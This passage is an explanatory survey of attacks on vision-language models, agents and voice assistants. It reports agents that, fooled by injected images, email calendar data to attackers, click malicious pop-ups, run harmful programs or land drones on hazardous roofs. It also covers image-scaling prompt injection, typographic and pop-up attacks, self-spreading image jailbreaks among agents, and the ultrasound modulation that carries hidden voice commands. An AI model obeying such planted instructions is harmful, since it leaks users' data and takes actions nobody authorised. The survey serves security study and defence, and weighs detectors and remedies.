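Another proposed explanation is that encoders rely on different regions of a picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows that ten encoders concentrate on different parts of the same image, so an attack may perturb regions that have little effect on the target model. The paper's method covers parts of a picture, records how an open model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that matter most. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models while making the images. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, because the attack combines several techniques. Maps from open encoders also can't show which regions a closed model relies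 on.

Differences in how products prepare images may also affect whether an attack succeeds. Jia and colleagues made their perturbations work under many changes of brightness and colour. Without this, success fell by 31 points on GPT-5.4 and 20 on GPT-5.5, but by only 8 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's software may handle brightness or colour differently before the image reaches the encoder, or its encoder may respond to them differently. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show what changed between GPT-5 and its harder-to-fool successors.

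### What counts as a success?

In nearly all of these tests, an attack succeeds if the model's description of the altered picture resembles its description of the target. Success therefore means that the model misperceives the picture, and a mistake such as calling a bus a dog does no harm by itself. A false description could cause harm if, for example, another program used it to decide whether to publish a picture, but the tests don't measure that.

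The description doesn't have to be very accurate either. Zhao and colleagues accept a similarity score of 0.3, while Jia and colleagues require 0.5. Because of this difference, one group's 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and the other's 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol would not show equally strong attacks even if the models were the same.

Keyword counts give a better idea than success rates of how much of the target comes through. Li and colleagues labelled each target with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many the model's description matched. M-Attack had a reported success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, but 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword and only 13% matched all of them. M-Attack-V2 showed a similar gap on GPT-6 Astra, with a success rate of 60%, while 69% of descriptions matched at least one keyword and 20% matched all of them. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48% matched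 every keyword, so the attack conveyed much more of the target.

These rates are therefore weak evidence that the fake timetable would make the model misread one departure time. Conveying the general subject of a picture is much easier than conveying its details, and one digit in a timetable is a very small detail. None of these tests targeted a detail like that.

The budget of 16/255 is also four times what some earlier white-box attacks needed. When Zhao and colleagues told volunteers to look for altered pictures, the volunteers correctly identified 42% of those made at this budget. At 8/255 they identified 27.4%, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 4/255 the success rate was at most 20% on the GPT-6 models. xAI's Grok 4.7 was an exception, with success rates of 98% at 8/255 and 57% at 4/255.

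### Why jailbreaks transfer less well

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open models to test whether images that make one model answer forbidden requests do the same to others. The images worked on the models they were made for, even when one image was made for several models at once. They had little or no effect on other models, including those that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked one. They transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as versions saved at different points in the same training run. Transfer improved when the researchers made the images using many models very similar to the target.

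This is consistent with the high rates for false descriptions. To make a model describe a dog, an attacker only has to get the altered picture's vectors close enough to those of a dog, and the language model then describes the picture as usual. A jailbreak has to make the language model act against its training, and a perturbation that does this to one model may not do it to another. Jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies outside the encoder.

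A recent white-box attack suggests what such an image may have to change. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) targets attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The attack searches for images that weaken the influence of the safety instructions and conversation markers at the start of the input and strengthen the image's influence. On Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023, this raised the jailbreak success rate from 68.8% to 94.4%. Successful images cut attention to the system's instructions by 80%.

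The search needs gradients from the later layers of the language model, which the attacker doesn't have for a commercial product. An image that disrupts those layers in Qwen-VL may also leave the corresponding layers of another model unaffected. That would explain Schaeffer and colleagues' results, but it is an inference. The models they tested are now old, and none were closed, so their study can't rule out a better method or a vulnerable commercial model. The rates for false descriptions on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 can't settle the question either, because those tests included no requests that the models would refuse.

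## How does text inside a picture become an instruction?

An attacker can also skip the calculations and write readable text on the picture, which is called a typographic attack. The maker of the fake timetable could print an instruction at the bottom for the model to recommend a taxi firm. Dai and colleagues point out that such attacks don't occur in models that handle only one kind of input. A typographic attack requires a model that can both recognise a word in an image and connect it with a meaning.

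### Why a label can override the object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units inside CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model. Many units responded to the same concept across different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues therefore tried putting false labels on ordinary objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an example in which CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten label reading "iPod".

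Goh and colleagues printed a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as waste containers, though the lettering changed only 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" worked on 62.2% of the photographs, and a row of dollar signs made CLIP classify 36.4% as piggy banks. Without added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

Reading the text in pictures helps CLIP match them with their captions, because the caption of a shop front or a book cover often repeats words that are visible in the picture. Training also does little to make CLIP distinguish a word from the thing it names, because a box labelled "tea" usually does contain tea.

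*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. It compares encoders with the same design but different training data, whose accuracy on objects with misleading labels ranged from 68% to 92%. An encoder trained only on pairs of pictures and captions that an older CLIP model rated as good matches scored 71%, while one trained on the unfiltered collection scored 89%. The filter may have favoured pictures that contain the words of their captions.

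### Do misleading labels still work?

Westerhoff and colleagues photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They then covered the word in a copy of each of the 1,162 photographs. The models had to choose between the object and the word for both versions. Across 99 encoders, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

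| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
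| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The encoder in LLaVA scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so it chose the written word more often than the object. Larger language models largely made up for this weakness, but size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.2 Vision still lost 28 points with 90 billion parameters. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the labels better, the complete model did not clearly improve.

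They repeated the test with typed words added digitally, which lowered the encoders' accuracy by 36 points. They consider the two kinds of text similar enough for research, but the results differed by ten points, so typed labels may exaggerate the effect of handwriting. The newest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025.

The larger language models also did better on tests of reading text in images. They evidently read a false label but resist it because they can tell the word "taxi" from a taxi. This makes a simple label less dangerous, but the models can also read a complete sentence in a picture, and their training has taught them to follow instructions.

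### When does a model obey visible text?

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote visible instructions on pictures and found that two open models ignored them. Newer models can follow such text if they can read it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) rendered 1,000 forbidden requests as black text on white 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. With letters 6 pixels high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2% of the requests and Mistral Large 3 with 15.0%. At 10 pixels, the rates were 21.6% and 73.5%, and larger letters made little difference.

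Heavy blurring of the text reduced the attack's success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected by rotation than Mistral, but tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on both. They report two different figures for the open model Qwen3-VL at 20 pixels, 48.2% and 43.4%, so small differences in these results mean little.

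In that experiment, the user told the model to obey the picture. An attack is much harder when the text comes from a third party, because the model also has the user's request to follow. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Repeat-After-Me*, using agents, models that can operate other software. The user gave the model a genuine task, such as extracting a field from a form, and the attacker could change only the image. An attack succeeded if the model revealed private information it had been given or issued a harmful command to another program. A command counted only if it named the right function and supplied the right arguments.

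Among existing methods, images computed on open models never succeeded, and conventional written instructions succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may learn less about following instructions from images than from text, and may treat words in a picture as data.

Conventional injections are written to make the model drop the user's task and take up another. Chen and colleagues instead wrote text that specifies the reply the attacker wants, which avoids giving the model two competing tasks. This change alone raised the average success rate of a single attempt to trigger a command from 8.7% to 31.7%. They then used a second language model to reword the text repeatedly, based on the target's responses. The final attack succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 82% of the time on three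 open models.

These results assume an attacker who can test many versions on the target model beforehand. They also show that the 18% for conventional text was low more because the attacks were weak than because the models were strong. Other tests can instead overstate how vulnerable models are. Chen and colleagues point out that *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested hidden instructions only when the user had set no competing task, which makes it easier for an attack to succeed.

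The text in Repeat-After-Me is a single line at the top of the image, and the attacker doesn't try to hide it. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark, also contains clearly visible handwritten or printed tasks that can distract current models from what the user asked. A user who glances at a crowded document might well miss such a line, and when an agent collects images by itself, there may be nobody looking at them.

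### Text that people are unlikely to notice

An attacker who expects the user to look at the picture can make the text faint, blend it into a texture, or replace it with pixel changes that form no letters. Some of the attacks in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) alter a photograph so that its vectors match those of a second picture that shows the written instruction. The paper scores answers that only describe the second picture separately from answers that contain the attacker's text.

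In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated scenes such as woven fabric, dense leaves and reptile scales with an instruction worked into the texture. They wanted models to miss the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but read it after the picture was shrunk. Four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, described 300 of these pictures at both sizes. A picture counted as a success only if the model reported the instruction from the small version and not from the large one.

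At 64 by 64 pixels, the average success rate was 58.75%. It fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336, so the effect depends on severe shrinking. An off-the-shelf image generator reached 41.08% at 64 pixels.

Zhao and colleagues asked the models which words they could see, which doesn't test whether the models would obey an instruction. When they placed the images in web pages that an agent was using, the agent's behaviour changed in only about 4% of cases. They also don't claim that people can't see the text, since they measure concealment by whether a model reports it at full size.

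### How shrinking a picture can reveal a message

When a product shrinks a large image to save processing, the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees. Nearest-neighbour reduction, the simplest method, shrinks an image by a factor of four in each direction by keeping one pixel from every block of four by four. A photograph of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 4,194,304 pixels, and the result depends only on the 262,144 (6.25%) that are kept.

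Suppose a letter in the small picture requires one pixel to be 160 brightness steps darker. The attacker darkens only the one pixel that will survive from the 16-pixel block, so the block becomes just 10 steps darker on average. This may be hard to see from a normal viewing distance. The area scaling method averages all 16 pixels, so the attacker would have to darken the whole block by 160 steps, which anyone would notice.

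Most products use smoother scaling methods than nearest-neighbour, such as bilinear or bicubic. These methods blend several pixels but can give some much more weight than others, so an attacker concentrates the changes on the pixels with the most weight. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this unequal weighting as the root cause of the attacks.

Researchers knew about image-scaling attacks before vision-language models became common. According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the shrunken image must match the attacker's target while the full-size image still looks like the original. The early attacks were aimed at image classifiers with small fixed inputs, often 224 by 224 pixels, and the target was normally a picture of a different object. In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person sees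 a sheep but the classifier receives a picture of a wolf. If a model can read text in images, the target can be a page of instructions instead.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on commercial products in August 2025. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on six of them:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
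- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, running Gemini
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The most serious result was on Gemini CLI. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the shrunken version contained instructions that made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The assistant accessed the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The attack also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which approved every such action without asking the user.

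Gemini CLI showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture, but at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the scaled version the model received. The attackers also had to work out which scaling method and software each product used, because the same image won't work on all of them.

Trail of Bits lists the work as a disclosure concerning Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark, but published no vendor replies or success rates. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not how reliable it was. Google has since released several newer Gemini models, but a new model alone would not have removed the flaw, because the hidden text appeared in the software that prepares images.

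In later academic work, Zeeshan's *Chameleon* (2025) reports that attacks that adapt to the target succeeded 84.5% of the time across several degrees of shrinking, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. Other preparation steps may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe (2025), mentions audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

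### Which remedies help?

Trail of Bits recommends that products always show users the image the model receives, including in command-line tools. Users who look at it can see text that appears only after the image is shrunk, but this doesn't protect an agent that fetches its own images.

A better scaling method, such as area scaling, which uses every pixel, prevents the easiest form of the attack. But Trail of Bits warns against relying on the choice of algorithm, because attacks extend beyond the three common methods it studied. The textured scenes support this warning. The text still emerged when Zhao and colleagues shrank them with a method that blends neighbouring pixels, probably because it lies in the coarse pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves. Trail of Bits prefers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, so that the model receives the same image the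 user sees.

A product that must shrink images can check whether shrinking changes their content. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, ScaleGuard, which reduced their attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the harmless images in the comparison. They also redesigned the attack once with knowledge of the detector. The new images succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. A real attacker would have kept the original images, which did better against the detector, so this test is only weak evidence that ScaleGuard would withstand a capable attacker.

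A filter that screens the text in images has to read the shrunken image that the model receives, because the original may contain different words. It also has to read at least as well as the model it protects, since text that is illegible to one system may be clear to another. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, letters 6 pixels high reduced Claude's compliance to about a twentieth of its peak, but reduced Qwen3-VL's only to about half.

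A filter can recognise the words in a picture more easily than it can identify which commands are addressed to the model, because ordinary pictures are full of commands such as "Keep out" or "Sign here". A filter that looks for open attempts to cancel the user's request might miss Chen and colleagues' text, which mainly dictates the reply. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose another signal, the distance between an image's vector and the vector of the text written in it. Attacks succeeded more often when this distance was small, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across font sizes. But the distance indicates how readable the text is, not whether it is hostile, and they did not test it as a filter.

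Training a model to treat text in images as data would address the problem more directly, and the low success rate of conventional injections suggests that current models already do this to some extent. But users often want the model to follow instructions in a picture, for example when they photograph a recipe or a worksheet and ask for help with the next step. The model therefore has to distinguish the instructions the user has authorised from the rest, and Chen and colleagues' results show that commercial models from 2026 still often fail to do this.

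## What can an attacker do when a model that sees can also act?

When a chatbot obeys an instruction in a picture, it produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent carries out its own decisions in a browser, on a computer or through a robot, often after the user has made a single request and stopped watching.

### How one misread screen affects the next

A screen-reading agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing a word, and software performs the action. The agent then takes another screenshot, which shows what changed. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

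*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) lists what the model typically receives at each step: the operator's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps, the screenshot, and a text description of the screen. A separate program, the screen parser, writes the description and draws numbered boxes around buttons and links so that the model can refer to them. Only the instructions and the request come from people the agent should obey. An advertisement or email from a third party appears in the screenshot, and its words may also appear in the description. Once the model has recorded its interpretation of the screen, the third party's content can also influence the record of earlier steps.

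Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the time of the last train home. The station's website shows the timetable next to a taxi firm's advertisement that looks like a button for evening departures.

1. The model mistakes the advertisement for part of the timetable and chooses to click on it.
2. The browser opens the taxi firm's page, and the agent records that it has opened the evening timetable.
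3. The next screenshot shows a list of pick-up times. Because of the record, the model reads them as train departures.
4. The agent tells the traveller that the last train leaves at 11:30.

The model misread the screen once, and its later choices followed from that mistake. The advertiser controlled a corner of the first screenshot and, after the click, nearly all of the second. A wrong click doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent could still have recovered by noticing the taxi firm's name and going back.

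If the agent can only read and report, the traveller gets a wrong time and can still check it. If it can also fill in forms and send messages, the same click could lead it to book a taxi and give the firm the traveller's phone number before the traveller sees any answer. Even a read-only agent can leak information if it may open any web address, because a request for a page can carry text to the site's owner.

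### Images computed to trigger an action

A model acts by writing a tool call, which is text in a set format that other software turns into an action, such as clicking a button, deleting a file or sending a message. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore force an action with the same search that forces the model to write a chosen sentence.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* that images can make a model call tools of the attacker's choice. The attacker could use this for actions such as deleting calendar events and leaking private conversations. According to a Chinese-language summary of the paper, the attack worked on the open model LLaMA-Adapter in about 98% of cases, including when the user's question had nothing to do with the image. The model is now outdated, and the attacker had access to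 its weights and supplied the whole image.

An attacker who posts a picture on social media controls only part of the screen that an agent captures. The parser may also draw boxes over the picture, and the agent usually shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it. Aichberger and colleagues therefore changed only a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, chose an area without boxes, and included the shrinking in their calculation. They tested agents based on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models in a simulated Windows environment, placing the patch in either a desktop background or a social media post.

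The patch made the model write a complete program, which the agent would run. One program filled the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reproduced the program exactly. Because the patch determined the whole program, the attack didn't require the agent to plan the harmful action.

A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked on that combination. With other requests, it worked between 57% and 100% of the time when the model always chose the likeliest next token. It never worked on other screens. This may be because the request is a small part of the thousands of tokens of text the model receives, while a new screen changes both the picture and the parser's description.

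Aichberger and colleagues then computed patches using 12 requests and 12 screens together. On new requests and screens, these patches succeeded every time when the model chose the most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it picked tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With a different parser, the rates ranged from 24% to 98%. The layouts varied less than those on real computers because no desktop icon covered the patch and the altered post always came first in the feed.

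They also tested whether a patch would work in the middle of a task. An agent started from an empty desktop, opened a browser and found the social media site, which took up to ten steps. When it then encountered the patch, the model's input included a record of its earlier actions. The patches were less effective in this test but still succeeded 38% to 67% of the time on new screens, depending on the program and how the model picked its tokens.

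One patch computed for three Llama models worked at least 92% of the time on each, but failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training. The instruction-trained version of that model was among the three. This failure to transfer resembles that of image jailbreaks, and it is the main obstacle to using such patches against commercial agents whose weights are secret.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack with a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is correct, but their experiments provide no success rate for a commercial agent.

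### Pop-ups that people would ignore

An attacker without access to the model's weights can put something visible on the screen that the agent may act on. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, November 2024) added pop-ups to desktop and web tasks. Five commercial models, all now outdated, clicked on a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked every time in one of the three test settings. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo completed 52% of a set of desktop tasks without pop-ups and 8% with them.

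In these tests, the attacker knew the user's request and put a short summary of it in the pop-up, which made it look relevant to the task. Real advertisers rarely have that information. When a language model guessed the request from the screen instead, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for a desktop agent that used only screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for a web agent that also received text descriptions. The desktop agent clicked a false virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the request, in 90.0% of steps, and the web agent did so in 1.1%.

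The default pop-ups also told the agent where to click. Without this information, the screenshot-only agent clicked on them in only 11.3% of steps, probably because it had trouble working out the position. Even at that rate, the agent would have an 83% chance of clicking at least once in a 15-step task if the steps were independent, although an agent that ignores a pop-up once will probably tend to ignore it again.

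Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement reduced the screenshot-only agent's click rate from 93.3% to only 66.5%. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues made the clicks lead nowhere, so they measured how easily pop-ups distracted agents but didn't test what the agents would do on a malicious page.

### Following an attack to the end

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses 306 tests to measure whether an agent completes an attacker's task. The tests use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The first three display the attacker's instructions in pop-ups, and the other two deliver them as messages. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or how the agent works. In more than half of the tests, the attacker asks the agent both to reveal private information and to make an unauthorised change, such as altering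 a file.

Three language models read the log of each test and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. The votes matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. Some agents controlled a whole computer, and others only a browser. The table shows the share of tests in which the agents completed the attacker's task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
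|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first three sites. In the Booking.com tests, Claude 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack 64.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for Claude 3.7.

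Cao and colleagues attribute the whole-computer agents' lower rates partly to Anthropic's defences, which include a protective layer around the model. The two kinds of agent faced different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, and on Messenger the same Claude model did better in the browser. The browser agents could also read the attacker's words in the page's code, so their results don't measure the visual route alone.

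Cao and colleagues came close to comparing an agent that reads with one that sends. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro either to summarise the user's emails or to reply to them. It attempted the attacker's task in 16.67% of cases when summarising and 96.67% when replying. They suggest that an instruction to send something fits the task better when the agent is already writing messages. But because the request changed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of permissions. Testing that would require keeping the request the same and removing the ability to send. Giving an agent a reading task doesn't reliably protect it either. The browser agents asked to summarise on BBC News attempted the attacker's task at least 94.7% of the time.

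Attacks also worked when the malicious message was the last in the inbox, so the agent reached it only after several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the message came late, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it came early. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered some attack success rates and raised others.

All of these models have since been replaced, but the Repeat-After-Me experiments of 2026 showed that text in an image can still trigger harmful commands in newer models. The Repeat-After-Me success rates aren't comparable with those from VPI-Bench, because a single command could count as a success, while VPI-Bench required the whole task to be completed.

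### When agents pass images to one another

An agent that has viewed a malicious image could also pass it on. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a patch could make agents share the post that contains it, though they didn't test this. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of spread among agents that chat with each other, using agents based on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023.

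Each agent had a memory of recent conversations and an album of up to ten recent images. In each round, the software randomly split the agents into pairs, each with a questioner and an answerer. The questioner made a plan, and a retrieval program chose the image from the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner asked about this image, and a copy went into the answerer's album.

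The malicious image's vector had to match almost any plan, so that the retrieval program would choose it over the other images. The image also had to make both agents produce the attacker's harmful text. Gu and colleagues computed the image using the weights of the model and the retrieval program. With 256 agents and a budget of 8/255, 89% of the agents had produced the text at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24.

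The spread follows the mathematics of an epidemic. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The average change in c per round is

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The division by two is there because only half of the agents are questioners. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. If β is at most 2γ, the image eventually disappears. A defence therefore doesn't have to block every copy, as long as agents lose the image fast enough relative to its spread.

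The time the image needs to reach a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the total number of agents. If every transfer succeeds and no agent loses the image, reaching the same share of a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than with a million.

Gu and colleagues also ran a simulation with a million agents, in which nearly all produced the harmful text before round 32. They describe it as starting from one agent, but they also report putting the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. The number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average, so one carrier would have led to fewer than 300,000 after 31 rounds. The experiment supports the epidemic model but doesn't show one infected agent reaching a million others in that time.

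The spread depended on several assumptions that favoured the attacker. The attacker had the weights of every model involved. When half of the agents used a different model, Gu and colleagues computed the image using both models. Agents met new partners at random, passed on images automatically and kept them long enough to share them. When each agent's album held two images instead of ten, new images displaced the malicious one sooner, and 44% of agents produced the harmful text in round 16 rather than 85%. A real group of agents with different closed models and separate memories would be much harder to infect this way.

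Written instructions in an image or in ordinary text infected no agents. That result may not hold for current models, which follow visible text much better than LLaVA-1.5 did.

### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

An attacker can give a robot instructions through its camera. Older physical attacks usually targeted one part of a vehicle's perception, for example with road patterns that confused its lane detection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles in which a vision-language model processes the scene and outputs a command in words, such as "stop". They used readable signs because they expected small perturbations to fail under real lighting and noise, and conventional patches to be limited by size and viewing angle.

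The attacker didn't have the model's weights but could query it, and knew the vehicle's task and the instructions its developer had given the model. Burbano and colleagues searched for wording and colours that worked across several pictures of a scene, since a real attacker wouldn't know exactly what the camera would capture. They tested GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, both now outdated. The rates below are for pictures they hadn't used in the search.

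| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car, simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, recorded road pictures with signs added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robotic vehicle, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
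| Real robotic vehicle, printed sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway. InternVL2.5 did so 33.1% of the time on the road pictures, so the sign added only about 18 points.

Most of these tests used single pictures, but in one simulation the model's choices controlled where a drone landed. The model always chose the clear roof when there were no signs, but placing a sign on the other roof, which had debris on it, made the model choose that one in 92% of runs. Burbano and colleagues replayed the same flight path each time, although the lighting and camera movement varied.

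In the test with real hardware, one robotic vehicle blocked another's way, so the correct command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues printed the signs, photographed them with the blocked vehicle's camera from different positions and in different light, and scored the commands the model gave for these photographs. The results show that printed signs can still change the model's decision when seen through a real camera. The test did not measure how often a moving vehicle would have crashed, or whether a separate collision sensor would have stopped it.

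A sign's wording generally mattered more than its appearance. In the search for the police car, a poorly chosen word never fooled GPT-4o, even in optimised colours, while well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 86.5% of the time. Colour made a larger difference in the landing test, where it raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in examples on the driving system, so people nearby might not understand an instruction that the vehicle can read.

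In one example, GPT-4o identified a collision risk in moving forward but instructed the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Making the model ignore all written instructions would prevent this, but Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle sometimes has to obey a stranger's sign, for example when a road worker directs traffic.

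## How can a voice assistant receive a command its owner does not notice?

Microphones can pick up signals that people can't hear, including ultrasound and light, so an attacker may be able to give a voice assistant a command in a busy room without anyone noticing. Most experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used devices that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. A 2026 study shows that near-ultrasonic sound can still carry speech into newer phones, and from there to language models.

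A smart speaker waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and treats what follows as a command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that assistants often act immediately, for example by opening a garage door on request. Some phones also check whether the wake word is in the owner's voice. Most attacks that hide a command from the owner target the microphone rather than the software behind it. Once the command is in the recording, the assistant processes it like any other speech, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients.

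### Audible commands that people don't recognise

The simplest way to hide a spoken command is to distort it until it no longer sounds like speech. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) credits two earlier papers, *Hidden Voice Commands* and *Cocaine Noodles*, with showing that this can work. Speech recognisers at the time first reduced a recording to a short list of numbers describing its broad mix of frequencies. An attacker could keep those numbers roughly the same while distorting everything else, so that people heard a garbled noise but the recogniser still produced the command.

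People do hear the noise, though, and *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by Song and Mittal, points out that it may make them suspicious. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), by Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, tested disguised commands played through an Amazon Echo's own speaker. A few worked, but too rarely for an attacker to depend on them. The paper's category of disguised commands also covers normal-sounding audio with computed changes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of heavy distortion.

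### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Adults hear frequencies up to about 20 kHz at best. A microphone should ignore anything higher, or at least pass it on at the same frequency so that a filter can remove it. In practice, the microphone and its amplifier also respond slightly to the square of the incoming sound. If the sound is s(t), the output is roughly

A·s(t) + B·s(t)²

where B is much smaller than A. To deliver speech m(t), the attacker plays a tone too high to hear and varies its strength in step with the speech:

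s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(ωt)

This sound has no audible component if the tone is high enough. But squaring it gives

B(1 + m(t))²/2 + B(1 + m(t))² cos(2ωt)/2

The device's filter removes the second part, which is at around twice the tone's frequency, along with the original ultrasound. The first part expands to B/2 + B·m(t) + B·m(t)²/2. The constant B/2 makes no sound, B·m(t) is the attacker's speech, and the last term is distortion. The filter can't remove the speech because it now has the same frequencies as a real voice.

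A single tone shows how much distortion to expect. If m(t) is a 400 Hz tone of strength a, the microphone produces that tone with strength Ba and an unwanted 800 Hz tone with strength Ba²/4. At a = 1, the unwanted tone is a quarter as strong as the wanted one. Halving a reduces this ratio to an eighth but also halves the strength of the recovered speech.

On one tablet, Zhang and colleagues found that some ultrasonic frequencies produced unwanted tones stronger than the wanted one, and speech recognition failed at those frequencies. The square term alone can't explain these tones. An attacker therefore has to adapt the signal to the device or correct for the distortion.

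### From centimetres to metres

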